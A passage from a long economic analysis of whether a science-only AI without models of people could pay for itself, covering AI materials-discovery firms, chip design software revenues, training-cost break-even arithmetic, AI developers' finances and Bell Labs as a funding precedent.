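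Other chemists soon disputed the result. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. The automated X-ray analysis was not reliable enough to distinguish these two arrangements.

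Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed GNoME's predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some of the predicted compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for ordinary products.

These criticisms show that stability is a small part of what a customer needs to know, but not that the energy predictions were wrong. A battery maker also wants to know how well a material conducts, how long it lasts, what it costs and whether a factory can make it by the ton. DeepMind released its predictions for the most stable materials for free, so GNoME brought in no direct revenue by which to judge their commercial value.

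### The materials companies

Investors have nevertheless put large sums into companies with similar aims. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's leaders, founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, a former head of research at OpenAI. The company raised $300 million in September 2025 to build AI scientists and the automated laboratories where they would test their ideas. Superconductors are a long-term goal. The company's early commercial work included training AI agents for a chip manufacturer that had trouble getting rid of heat.

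Lila Sciences, which combines AI with automated laboratories and works on both biology and materials, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. Owning laboratories lets a company collect data that its rivals lack, but it adds a cost that a software-only supplier would not have.

CuspAI, in Cambridge, England, raised $100 million in September 2025. It uses AI to propose materials with the properties a customer specifies, and has worked with Kemira, a Finnish chemical company, on removing persistent pollutants from water. Orbital Materials raised $16 million in early 2024. It gave away Orb, its model for simulating atoms, and concentrated on products, including a carbon-capture material it planned to test in an Amazon data center.

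Citrine Informatics, founded in 2013, is the oldest of the five companies and the closest to selling access to a technical AI. Its software learns from a manufacturer's own experiments and suggests which mixture to try next, mostly to improve existing products. Citrine has survived for more than a decade, but on far less investment than Periodic Labs raised in its first round.

All five were private when they raised this money, so they did not have to publish accounts like Recursion's. Their funding shows what investors hope for, but there is no comparable public evidence that their revenue covers their costs.

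### Why a new material earns less than a new drug

A new material can take longer than a drug to reach the market. The White House's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the usual time from initial research to first use at 10 to 20 years. An aircraft manufacturer has to know how an alloy will behave after years of stress and corrosion, and may need regulators to approve the part made from it. Even after a material passes its tests, the manufacturer may have to change its equipment and find a reliable supplier.

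New materials also usually have lower profit margins than new drugs, because a manufacturer can often keep using the old material, while a patient with a serious disease may have no alternative.

Suppose a drug and a material each bring in $1 billion a year, and production costs leave 80% of the drug's revenue and 10% of the material's. An AI supplier that receives a tenth of the remainder would get $80 million a year from the drug and $10 million from the material. If the drug takes 10 years to reach the market and the material takes 15, the first year's payment would be worth about $31 million today for the drug and $2.4 million for the material, at a 10% discount rate. The drug payment would therefore be worth about 13 times as much, assuming that both products succeed.

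Drug companies also get stronger patent protection for their molecules than materials companies get for their materials. A rival can sometimes avoid a patent on an alloy or battery material by changing the proportions slightly, and the result may work just as well. A patent on a manufacturing process is hard to enforce if nobody can tell from the finished product how a rival made it. US law delays generic copies of a new drug for several years even if the drug has no patent.

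Unlike a drug, a new coating or catalyst does not usually need a trial with hundreds of patients, so a materials company can afford many more failures. A science-only developer might earn less from each material than from a drug but get results sooner and more often, particularly from improvements that fit into an existing factory.

### Which companies rely on general language models

Most of the specialized models behind these discoveries do not need to model people, so a strict science-only AI could do this kind of work. Schrödinger simulates the forces between atoms, Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, and Recursion's maps come from images of cells. GNoME and Orb were trained on atomic structures.

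BenevolentAI's searches and A-Lab's recipes depended on published papers, so both would need at least the filtered version. Periodic Labs and Lila rely more on language models because they want an AI that can read research, form a hypothesis and plan an experiment. In 2023, Insilico added a ChatGPT-based assistant to its software for finding drug targets.

Recursion now seems to use both approaches, pairing general models with its private data. It does not name the models behind its agents, but it says its target-finding agent combines "frontier AI reasoning" with its own maps and lets scientists get results in hours that used to take weeks. Another set of agents has cut the time needed to analyze a molecule's structure from four hours to 30 minutes.

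A developer of science-only AI has to compete with two kinds of supplier. Specialized companies already have models of cells, proteins and crystals, and can connect them to a general assistant that reads papers and talks to the scientists. Anthropic and OpenAI, which supply such assistants, also moved into biotechnology in 2026 and may increasingly compete for the discoveries too.

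## Chip design and engineering software as precedents

Companies that sell software to engineers have a much better financial record than companies that use AI to discover drugs and materials. Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest suppliers of chip design software, have been in business since the 1980s and earn billions of dollars a year. Their programs mostly calculate how circuits behave, which requires almost no knowledge of people.

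### From a written description to a chip

An advanced processor has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand. Electronic design automation (EDA) software places most of them.

Engineers start by describing the circuit's behavior in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A counter that adds one on each tick of the clock and goes back to zero if the reset signal is on takes only a few lines. Simulators run the description on test inputs, and formal verification tools try to prove that it obeys certain rules for every possible input. A synthesis tool then turns the description into a network of logic gates. Placement and routing tools position the gates and draw the wires between them.

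The software must also check that every signal arrives before the next tick. For each path through the circuit,

t(gates) + t(wires) + t(setup) ≤ T

where T is the time between ticks and t(setup) is how long the signal has to hold steady before the tick. At 4 gigahertz, T is 250 picoseconds. If the gates on a path take 160 picoseconds, the wires 70 and the setup 30, the path is 10 picoseconds too slow, and the tool has to move the gates closer together or use faster ones. A last set of checks compares the drawn shapes with the factory's rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires, and with the intended circuit.

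People still have to decide what the chip is for, and misunderstandings at that stage cause many of the faulty chips described earlier. Once the description is written, though, most of the software's work has a complete specification.

Customers pay for chip design software because a mistake in a chip costs much more than a mistake in an app. The factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask, and a full set of masks for an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars. A corrected version takes months to make. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly, because a lookup table was missing a few entries. Intel set aside $475 million, mainly to replace the chips.

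Suppose a second version of a chip would cost $50 million to make and delay another $100 million of profit. A tool that cut the chance of needing one from 50% to 40% would save its buyer $15 million on average. The buyer can try the tool on an old design before paying, without the seller having to reveal how it works, so Arrow's information paradox does not arise.

### What Synopsys and Cadence earn

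For the year to October 2025, Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $7.05 billion. It spent $2.48 billion of that, or 35%, on research and development, and had an operating profit of $915 million, or 13%. Its operating margin fell from 22% the year before, partly because it bought Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software, and has to record over several years the cost of the technology and customer contracts it acquired.

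Synopsys (2026) expected revenue of about $9.7 billion for the year ending in October 2026, with an operating margin of 10.4% under standard accounting rules and 41.5% by its own adjusted measure. The adjusted measure leaves out the shares it gives its staff, which are a real cost. Adding back only the accounting charge for acquired assets gives a margin of 27%, which is probably the fairest guide to the software's profitability.

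Cadence has made fewer large acquisitions, so its accounts are easier to read. Cadence's *14% Revenue Growth and ~45% Non-GAAP Operating Margin for 2025* reports 2025 revenue of $5.30 billion and an operating margin of 28.2% under standard accounting rules (GAAP). Cadence spent about a third of its revenue on research in 2024. In October 2026 it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to 21%, according to EconoTimes' *Cadence Raises 2026 Revenue-Growth Outlook to 21% After Revenue Rises 22%* (2026). That implies 2026 revenue of about $6.4 billion.

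These results are much better than Schrödinger's. But each generation of chips brings smaller transistors and new physical effects, so both companies have to spend heavily on research to keep their customers. A science-only developer would probably have to do the same, and its training cost would then recur every few years.

### Simulation and mathematical software

Other engineering software companies have built similar businesses. Ansys became known for finite element analysis, which predicts how an object responds to forces or heat. To find out whether a bracket will bend, the software divides it into thousands of small pieces, each of which pushes and pulls on its neighbors like a spring. It then solves

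Ku = f

where f lists the forces on the bracket, K describes the stiffness of the pieces and u is how far each point moves. Smaller pieces usually give a more accurate answer but take longer to compute. Synopsys paid about $35 billion for Ansys in July 2025 and expected it to bring in $2.98 billion in fiscal 2026, so the price was almost 12 times a year's revenue.

MathWorks sells MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work, and Simulink, which engineers use to model control systems such as a car's cruise control. The company is private and doesn't publish full accounts, but its revenue is more than $1 billion a year. The French company Dassault Systèmes, whose CATIA software is a standard tool for designing aircraft and cars, had revenue of about €6.2 billion in 2024. Some of that came from software for coordinating projects and running clinical trials, so it is a less pure example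 of a technical business.

All of these companies need to understand people to design menus, write manuals, train customers and negotiate contracts. Synopsys spends about 15% of its revenue on sales and marketing, and the companies that report to the chip design industry's trade body had 71,396 employees in the second quarter of 2026. These companies show that staff can supply the knowledge of people while the software does the physics. A strict science-only AI could be sold in the same way, but its developer would have to hire a similar workforce.

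### The toolmakers' share of chip revenue

Chip design tools are a good test of how much a supplier of technical knowledge can earn, because no advanced chip can be made without them. Quarterly totals published by the ESD Alliance (2026), a trade body that collects confidential sales figures from electronic design automation (EDA) companies, add up to $21.2 billion for 2025. According to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B*, chip sales that year were $795.6 billion, so EDA revenue was equal to 2.7% of chip sales.

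That share depends heavily on what the comparison includes. The sector's revenue comes from software tools and from licensed circuit designs, which a chipmaker can buy ready-made and put into its own product. In the first quarter of 2026, licensed designs brought in 41% of revenue and software tools about 55%, according to the ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Chip sales also include memory chips, which repeat one simple pattern many times and need less design work per dollar of sales. DQI's *AI drives record chips sales in 2025* puts sales of logic chips, such as processors, at $301.9 billion.

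| Comparison | Design revenue | Chip revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole design sector and all chips, 2025 | $21.2 billion | $795.6 billion | 2.7% |
| Tools only and all chips, 2025 (using the early 2026 mix) | $11.8 billion | $795.6 billion | 1.5% |
| Whole design sector and logic chips, 2025 | $21.2 billion | $301.9 billion | 7.0% |
| Whole design sector and all chips, second quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $403.3 billion | 1.4% |

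The share roughly halved between 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 because chip sales grew much faster than toolmakers' revenue. Toolmakers' revenue rose 12.2% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year* (2026). Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales hit $403 billion in Q2* (2026) reports that chip sales in June were 123.6% higher than a year before. Toolmakers charge mainly for design work, so they gain little when AI companies buy many more copies of the same chip or pay more for memory. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) suggests that the share will stay low for the full year.

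Makers of chip factory equipment do much better. SEMI (2026), the trade association for electronics manufacturing, puts their 2025 sales at $135.1 billion, or 17% of chip sales. A chipmaker needs many more machines to double its output, but it can print the extra chips from the same design. An AI that finds better designs is like the software in this respect.

The 2.7% is a share of chip revenue, so it is not comparable to Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2% of the value of their innovations, although the numbers are close. Chip revenue has to cover the cost of making the chips, and it leaves out whatever the chips are worth to buyers beyond their price. The toolmakers' share of the total value is therefore hard to work out, and the 2.7% measures only what they collect from an industry that cannot do without them.

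Over the four quarters to June 2026, the whole design sector took in about $22.5 billion, a third of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue. Even if a science-only AI won a tenth of the sector's sales, it would bring in only about $2.2 billion a year. That would be a good business for most software companies, but a modest one for a developer of frontier models.

### Why these businesses are profitable

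Chip design software is expensive to replace. Engineers spend years learning one company's tools and write thousands of scripts to connect them. A chipmaker that changes supplier mid-project risks a delay that could cost more than the software. Customers usually sign contracts for several years, so Synopsys ended fiscal 2025 with $11.4 billion of work under contract but not yet delivered, equal to more than a year and a half of revenue.

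The toolmakers also work closely with chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which give them confidential files on the electrical behavior of their next process and the shapes it can print. The manufacturers then test the tools and certify those that give accurate results. Few customers would risk a set of masks on a new tool without that certification.

Partly for these reasons, the EDA market has few competitors. By common estimates, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together have about three-quarters of it. In May 2025, the US government restricted sales of this software to Chinese customers to put pressure on China, and it lifted the restrictions in July. The restrictions would have had little effect if good substitutes had been easy to find.

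A science-only AI would start with none of these advantages, and most of them would work against it. Its developer would have to earn the factories' trust, get access to their files and persuade engineers to change how they work. The developer could avoid some of this by having its AI propose layouts and a certified tool check them. But the customer would still need a license from Synopsys or Cadence, and those companies could add a similar AI to their own products.

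The developer might do better to sell its system to the toolmakers, which would bring customers, factory certification and sales staff. But it could not expect a high price, because there are only three large buyers and each could build its own version.

### The AI already in design tools

Chip layout suits an AI without human models particularly well, because software can score the result. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described such a system in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. The program places the large blocks of a chip on a grid one at a time, and another method then fills in the small parts. The reward for the finished layout is

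R = −(wire length) − λ(congestion) − γ(density)

where λ and γ set how much it matters that too many wires or parts crowd into one area. The program practiced on blocks from earlier chips and could then lay out a new block in under six hours. Google, which now calls the method AlphaChip, has used it on several generations of its AI processors.

Other researchers doubt that Google's method is better than older ones. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that simulated annealing, an older search technique, usually did at least as well. Google's researchers replied that the test had not first trained the method on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Neither method needs information about people. A strict system could generate its own training data by trying layouts and scoring them, which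 avoids the data shortage that would make it hard for such a system to learn ordinary programming.

Synopsys and Cadence already sell AI that does not model people. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020 and Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021. Both use reinforcement learning to search for combinations of settings in the companies' own layout tools that make a chip faster, smaller or less power-hungry. By early 2023, according to Synopsys, customers had used DSO.ai on 100 chips sent for manufacture. So there is demand for such AI, but established companies are meeting it by adding to software their customers already have.

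The newer products rely on general models. In 2023 Synopsys introduced an assistant, built with Microsoft on OpenAI's models, that answers engineers' questions about its tools and helps write scripts. Nvidia built an assistant called ChipNeMo by further training Meta's general model Llama 2 on Nvidia's design documents and code. Engineers could ask it technical questions, and Nvidia also tested it on summarizing bug reports for managers and suggesting who should fix each bug. A filtered system could probably explain an error message or write a script, but it would be worse at judging what a manager needs to know.

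Cadence and Synopsys now want AI agents to carry out longer stretches of design work. *Cadence Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Underscore AI-Led EDA Momentum* (Burke, 2026) lists these agents among the sources of growth that Cadence emphasized in February. It is still unclear how much customers are paying for them. *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts on an October call asked Cadence how much of its growth came from agents and how much from the AI hardware boom. Cadence also pointed to new customers, including space and finance companies that have begun designing their own chips. These companies may have fewer experienced chip designers than Intel or Nvidia, so they may have more need for an assistant that can work out what they mean.

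## Spreading training costs across many markets

A tenth of the chip design market would be worth only about $2 billion a year to a science-only developer. But the developer could also sell the same system to drug companies, materials makers and engineers, and every sale would help cover the cost of training it once. General assistants already spread their costs this way across many more markets.

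### Paying once for training and again for every answer

Besides the fixed cost of training, a developer pays for computing each time somebody uses the model. According to *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (PitchBook, 2026), answers are expensive to produce because a language model writes them one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the whole model from memory for each token. By contrast, the model reads a prompt in one pass.

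Anthropic charges five times as much for text that Claude writes as for text that it reads. Sacra's profile of Anthropic (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs the customer eight cents. If half of that pays for computing, four cents are left for training, and a developer would need 250 billion such requests to recover $10 billion in training costs.

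Having many customers also makes each answer cheaper, because the chips can process many requests each time they read the model from memory. A science-only AI serving a few thousand laboratories might often leave its chips half idle. Its developer could rent chips only when it needed them, but Anthropic told investors that it pays significantly more for computing power on short-term commitments than under multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

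Long infrastructure contracts turn part of the cost of serving customers into a fixed cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $630 billion of these contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If demand falls in one market, a developer with only technical customers has fewer other uses for its spare chips than a developer with many kinds of customer.

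### The break-even share

Let R be the yearly revenue of a general assistant and a the share of it that a science-only AI could earn. Let m be the margin, the fraction of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and T the yearly cost of training. The science-only AI covers its training if

a × R × m ≥ T

so it needs a share of at least T / (Rm). With revenue of $60 billion, a margin of 50% and a training cost of $10 billion, the share is 10 / 30, or one-third. If training cost $5 billion, one-sixth would be enough.

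This formula leaves out the cost of entering each market. For general assistants, that cost is close to zero because customers describe their own work in ordinary language. According to Sacra, about 40 million smaller customers supplied 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. That is about $230 per customer, far too little to pay for a specialist's visit.

Technical markets often need more preparation. An AI that lays out chips needs a factory's confidential files and certification, and one that predicts side effects needs data on drugs that failed. Suppose a developer enters 10 technical markets, each bringing in $1 billion a year at a 50% margin, and spends $300 million a year in each on data, testing and specialist staff. Each market then contributes $200 million a year toward training instead of $500 million, so the 10 together could support a training bill of only $2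 billion a year.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts imply

Anthropic's recent growth shows that extra revenue can sharply reduce the cost of computing per dollar earned. In the first quarter of 2025, the company spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought more short-term capacity, which is expensive.

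Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. The spending figure combines training, research and serving customers, so it limits what the margin on serving customers could be but doesn't give it directly. If serving customers took 40% of revenue, or $13.3 billion, the margin would be 60% and the other $5.5 billion would have gone to training and research. At that margin, a developer with the same training and research bill would need 28% of Anthropic's revenue to cover it.

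| Margin after serving customers | Implied training and research computing, nine months | Share of revenue needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.2 billion | 13% |
| 60% | $5.5 billion | 28% |
| 70% | $8.8 billion | 38% |
| 80% | $12.2 billion | 46% |

The needed share rises with the margin. A higher margin means Anthropic spent less on serving customers and, because total spending is fixed, more on research.

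The 50% row is hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. Nine months at that pace would have cost $3.1 billion, which corresponds to a needed share of about 18%. The company has probably increased its research spending since. The filtered version's addressable revenue would reach 18% mainly in scenarios where most coding work comes with a good specification.

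Developers also have costs other than computing. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, was 15% in the third quarter. That implies about $4.5 billion in non-computing spending, such as salaries and sales. A science-only developer would need fewer salespeople, but it would still need researchers.

OpenAI's losses suggest that even a general assistant may not cover its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it earned. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. A science-only AI with OpenAI's costs would lose money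 even if it earned all of OpenAI's revenue.

Some of these losses come from timing. In a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Amodei described a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year, while its developer spends $1 billion training a successor. The first model has paid for itself, but the company reports an $800 million loss for that year. A science-only developer could show a profit by not training a successor, as long as its customers were content with the old model.

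### The cost of everything before the final training run

Estimates of a model's cost often count only the final training run, which produces the released version. Before that, researchers run smaller experiments, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research computing at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. They took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, both smaller Chinese developers.

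The T in the break-even formula has to include all of these costs. At OpenAI's ratio, a $1 billion final run means about $10 billion in research spending, which raises the break-even share in the $60 billion example from 3% to 33%.

A developer that follows others can skip some experiments by reading published research, studying rival models or training on their outputs, which leaves more of its budget for the final run. MiniMax's higher ratio fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. A science-only developer could use published training methods, but it could not safely train on a general assistant's outputs. It would also have to run experiments that no general developer needs, such as testing how much human material a filter can remove before the model gets worse at chemistry.

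Low research spending does not guarantee a profit if revenue is also small. According to Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax had $53 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $38 million of it on serving customers. The remaining $15 million covered about a tenth of its $142 million research computing bill. Z.ai also covered about a tenth of its bill. Anthropic's research computing bill for 2025 was billions of dollars higher, but the company covered 44% of it.

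### How quickly a model loses its value

If an AI model stayed useful for 20 years, as some engineering software does, its developer could recover the training cost slowly. So far, general models have become outdated much faster. Companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Sacra reports that they shift work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task.

Suppose that, as rivals release better models, the gross profit from a model (its revenue minus the cost of serving customers) starts at P per month and halves every h months. The model's total gross profit over its life is then

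P × h / ln 2

If h were nine months, which is only an assumption, total profit would be about 13 times the first month's profit. A model that started at $1 billion a month in profit would earn about $13 billion. A science-only AI that started at $300 million a month would earn about $3.9 billion, no matter how long it stayed on sale.

Customers can switch AI providers quickly, as the third quarter of 2026 showed. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models were weaker in practice than rival ones. OpenAI's growth recovered in the same quarter as demand for its newer models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic estimated that discounts and price cuts on new models had cost it about $600 million in revenue since the second quarter.

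Prices for scientific ability have fallen especially fast. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold per year. At that rate, an answer that sells for $20 today would sell for 50 cents in a year.

Profit from a science-only AI might decline more slowly if customers signed multi-year contracts or built the AI into their work, as chipmakers do with design tools. But a laboratory that uses an AI through a chat window or an API can switch suppliers in an afternoon.

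### Whether a specialized model would be cheaper

A science-only developer doesn't have to match a general developer's spending if a specialized model can do the same technical work with less training. Some specialized models have cost very little to train. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes a final training run that used 128 processor cores for about 11 days. At the roughly $1 per core-hour that Google then charged its cloud customers, that run would have cost about $34,000, though the years of research before it were far more expensive.

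Larger scientific models are still inexpensive by the standards of general assistants. ESM3, which Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) present in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, learned from billions of protein sequences and designed a new fluorescent protein. Its training took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu convert such figures to dollars with

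cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training ESM3 would cost about $2.7 million on chips that rent for $2.25 an hour and have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, if they ran at 25% of that speed. The strict version could therefore be affordable to train even if its addressable revenue were very small.

A developer that sells narrow models has to train one for each market, because models such as AlphaFold and ESM3 cannot write proofs or lay out a chip. The developer therefore gives up most of the benefit of spreading one training bill across markets, but it may not need that benefit if each model is inexpensive enough. If 20 narrow models each cost $30 million including research, the total is $600 million, and any model that fails to sell loses only $30 million.

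A filtered version would have to reason about science in general, where specialized models have a worse record. The closest attempt was Galactica, a language model that Taylor, Kardas and colleagues at Meta trained mostly on scientific papers and reference works (*Galactica*, 2022). It scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while PaLM, a general model from Google that had used about eight times as much computation, scored 8.8%. On that comparison, specialization seemed to produce better results with less computation.

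The main difficulty for a cheaper specialized model is that a general developer can usually add the same specialist data to a model that other markets have paid for. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes how Google gave PaLM extra training on mathematical text equal to about 3% of its original training data. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6% on the MATH benchmark. Google had already paid for PaLM, so the specialist version cost it little more.

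Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration after three days because the model wrote convincing but false scientific text.

Language models built for finance and medicine have also scored below general-purpose models. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model on data that was about half financial. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan et al., 2023) reports that this model answered 43% of one set of questions about company accounts correctly, compared with 76% for GPT-4. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee et al., 2023) reports that better prompting alone raised GPT-4's score on medical examination questions to 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine.

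These comparisons show what customers could choose between, and few customers would pay for the weaker model just because its developer had spent less on it. GPT-4 was almost certainly a much larger model, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of specialization.

A small specialized model can still be cheaper than a large general one when the task is narrow. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. After four days of training on eight chips, it solved 50.6% of a standard set of exercises, more than many models 10 times its size. However, its training data included textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. To save money this way, a science-only developer would have to use text from the kind of system it wants to avoid.

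### Whether general text improves technical reasoning

Training on stories, arguments and conversations might make general models better at technical work by improving their reasoning, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. If it does, a science-only AI would start at a disadvantage that no amount of money could remove.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a small language model on more general text or on computer code before mathematics improved its mathematical ability. The model had already been trained on general text. After mathematical training alone, it scored 13.1% on MATH and 20.5% on a set of school arithmetic problems. Adding 400 billion tokens of general text before the mathematics raised the MATH score to 14.4% but lowered the arithmetic score to 19.1%. Adding the same amount of code instead raised both scores, to 15.3% and 21.9%.

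In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents had most influenced two models' answers to mathematical questions. These documents often showed how to do a similar calculation, as a formula or code, and seldom contained the answer itself.

Both results are encouraging for the filtered version, which could keep the code and the worked examples. But neither experiment tested a model that had never read general text, so a model may still need some at the start. The strict version would also have to do without most of the worked examples.

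### General models in mathematics

Specialized AI systems led in mathematics for a while, but general models have since caught up. Mathematics should be the best market for a science-only AI, because a precisely stated problem is already a complete specification. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's specialized systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into formal language. A year later, a version of Gemini solved five of the six new problems in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for a general reasoning model.

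The leading results of 2026 came from the developers of general assistants. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Khanna, Putterman and Song credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas in their fast new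 method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network.

A science-only AI would therefore meet its strongest rivals in the field that suits it best. Their strength is more simply explained by their developers' budgets than by the idea that understanding people helps with proofs. Anthropic and OpenAI can spend far more on training and experiments because writers, programmers and customer service departments help pay for them. If budgets are the explanation, a science-only developer with equal funding might do just as well, but it would have to find the money elsewhere.

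These proofs also do not show that mathematics makes money. Sacra notes that Anthropic has not separately disclosed any commercially significant revenue from scientific research. A general developer can treat the proof of a famous theorem as research or publicity, but a company that sold only mathematics would need customers for its proofs.

### Where specialized systems still lead

General models have not replaced specialized ones for predicting molecular structures. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, potential drugs and other molecules. AlphaFold 3 works with the positions of atoms instead of sentences. A general assistant that needs such a structure can look it up or run a specialized model, as a chemist would.

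Weather forecasting is similar. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained a model called GraphCast on 39 years of weather data, using 32 chips for about four weeks. It produced a 10-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of the 1,380 measures they compared. Such models lead in fields with plenty of measurements and a clear way to score predictions, and training on more text would add little to either.

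These are the strict version's best prospects, and developers of general assistants could even become its customers. But a model that costs little to train also costs little to copy. DeepMind restricted the commercial use of AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024. By November, MIT researchers had released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that is free for commercial use. GraphCast beat the European weather center's conventional forecasting system, and the center has run its own AI forecasting model since February 2025.

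A strict developer could protect its prices with private data, for example from experiments nobody else has paid for. But this would bring back a large fixed cost, for laboratories instead of chips. That cost would be hard to spread across markets, because protein measurements are of little use to a customer who wants a better alloy.

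## Funding a science-only system from a general assistant's revenue

A company that sells a general assistant could use that revenue to fund a science-only AI, which then would not have to make a profit. The 20 narrow models in the earlier example would cost $600 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue. A filtered version with a $10 billion annual research budget would take about 15% of that revenue. Anthropic could afford this, at least for a while, since Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October.

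### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

The most famous science program of this kind is Bell Labs, the research subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T. It had 6,000 employees in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. AT&T paid for basic science because nobody knew, when it founded the laboratory in 1925, which parts of science would help with telephones.

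AT&T could afford this because it was a regulated monopoly that controlled 98% of US long-distance facilities in 1956. Regulators limited its profit to a set return on its capital. In simplified form, such a company may collect

costs + (r × capital)

where r is the permitted rate of return. If the company spends another $50 million on research and the regulator accepts it as a cost, the company can charge callers another $50 million. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* puts the contribution to research and development at a few pennies of every dollar that Americans paid for toll calls. Callers who objected had almost nowhere else to go.

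Even so, AT&T's research followed its business. More than half of its patents applied mainly to industries outside telecommunications, but in 1956 the company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of those industries and license its existing patents for free. Watzinger and colleagues found that AT&T then shifted its research toward telecommunications, the only field it could still sell in.

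A court-ordered breakup ended AT&T's monopoly in 1984. Research managers at Bell Labs then put more money into software and speech recognition and less into robotics and physics, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*. Dick Slusher, who worked at the labs for 41 years, says in Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* that for 30 of those years the standard was "Do good physics." Later it was to help the company, and finally to work on something that outsiders would fund.

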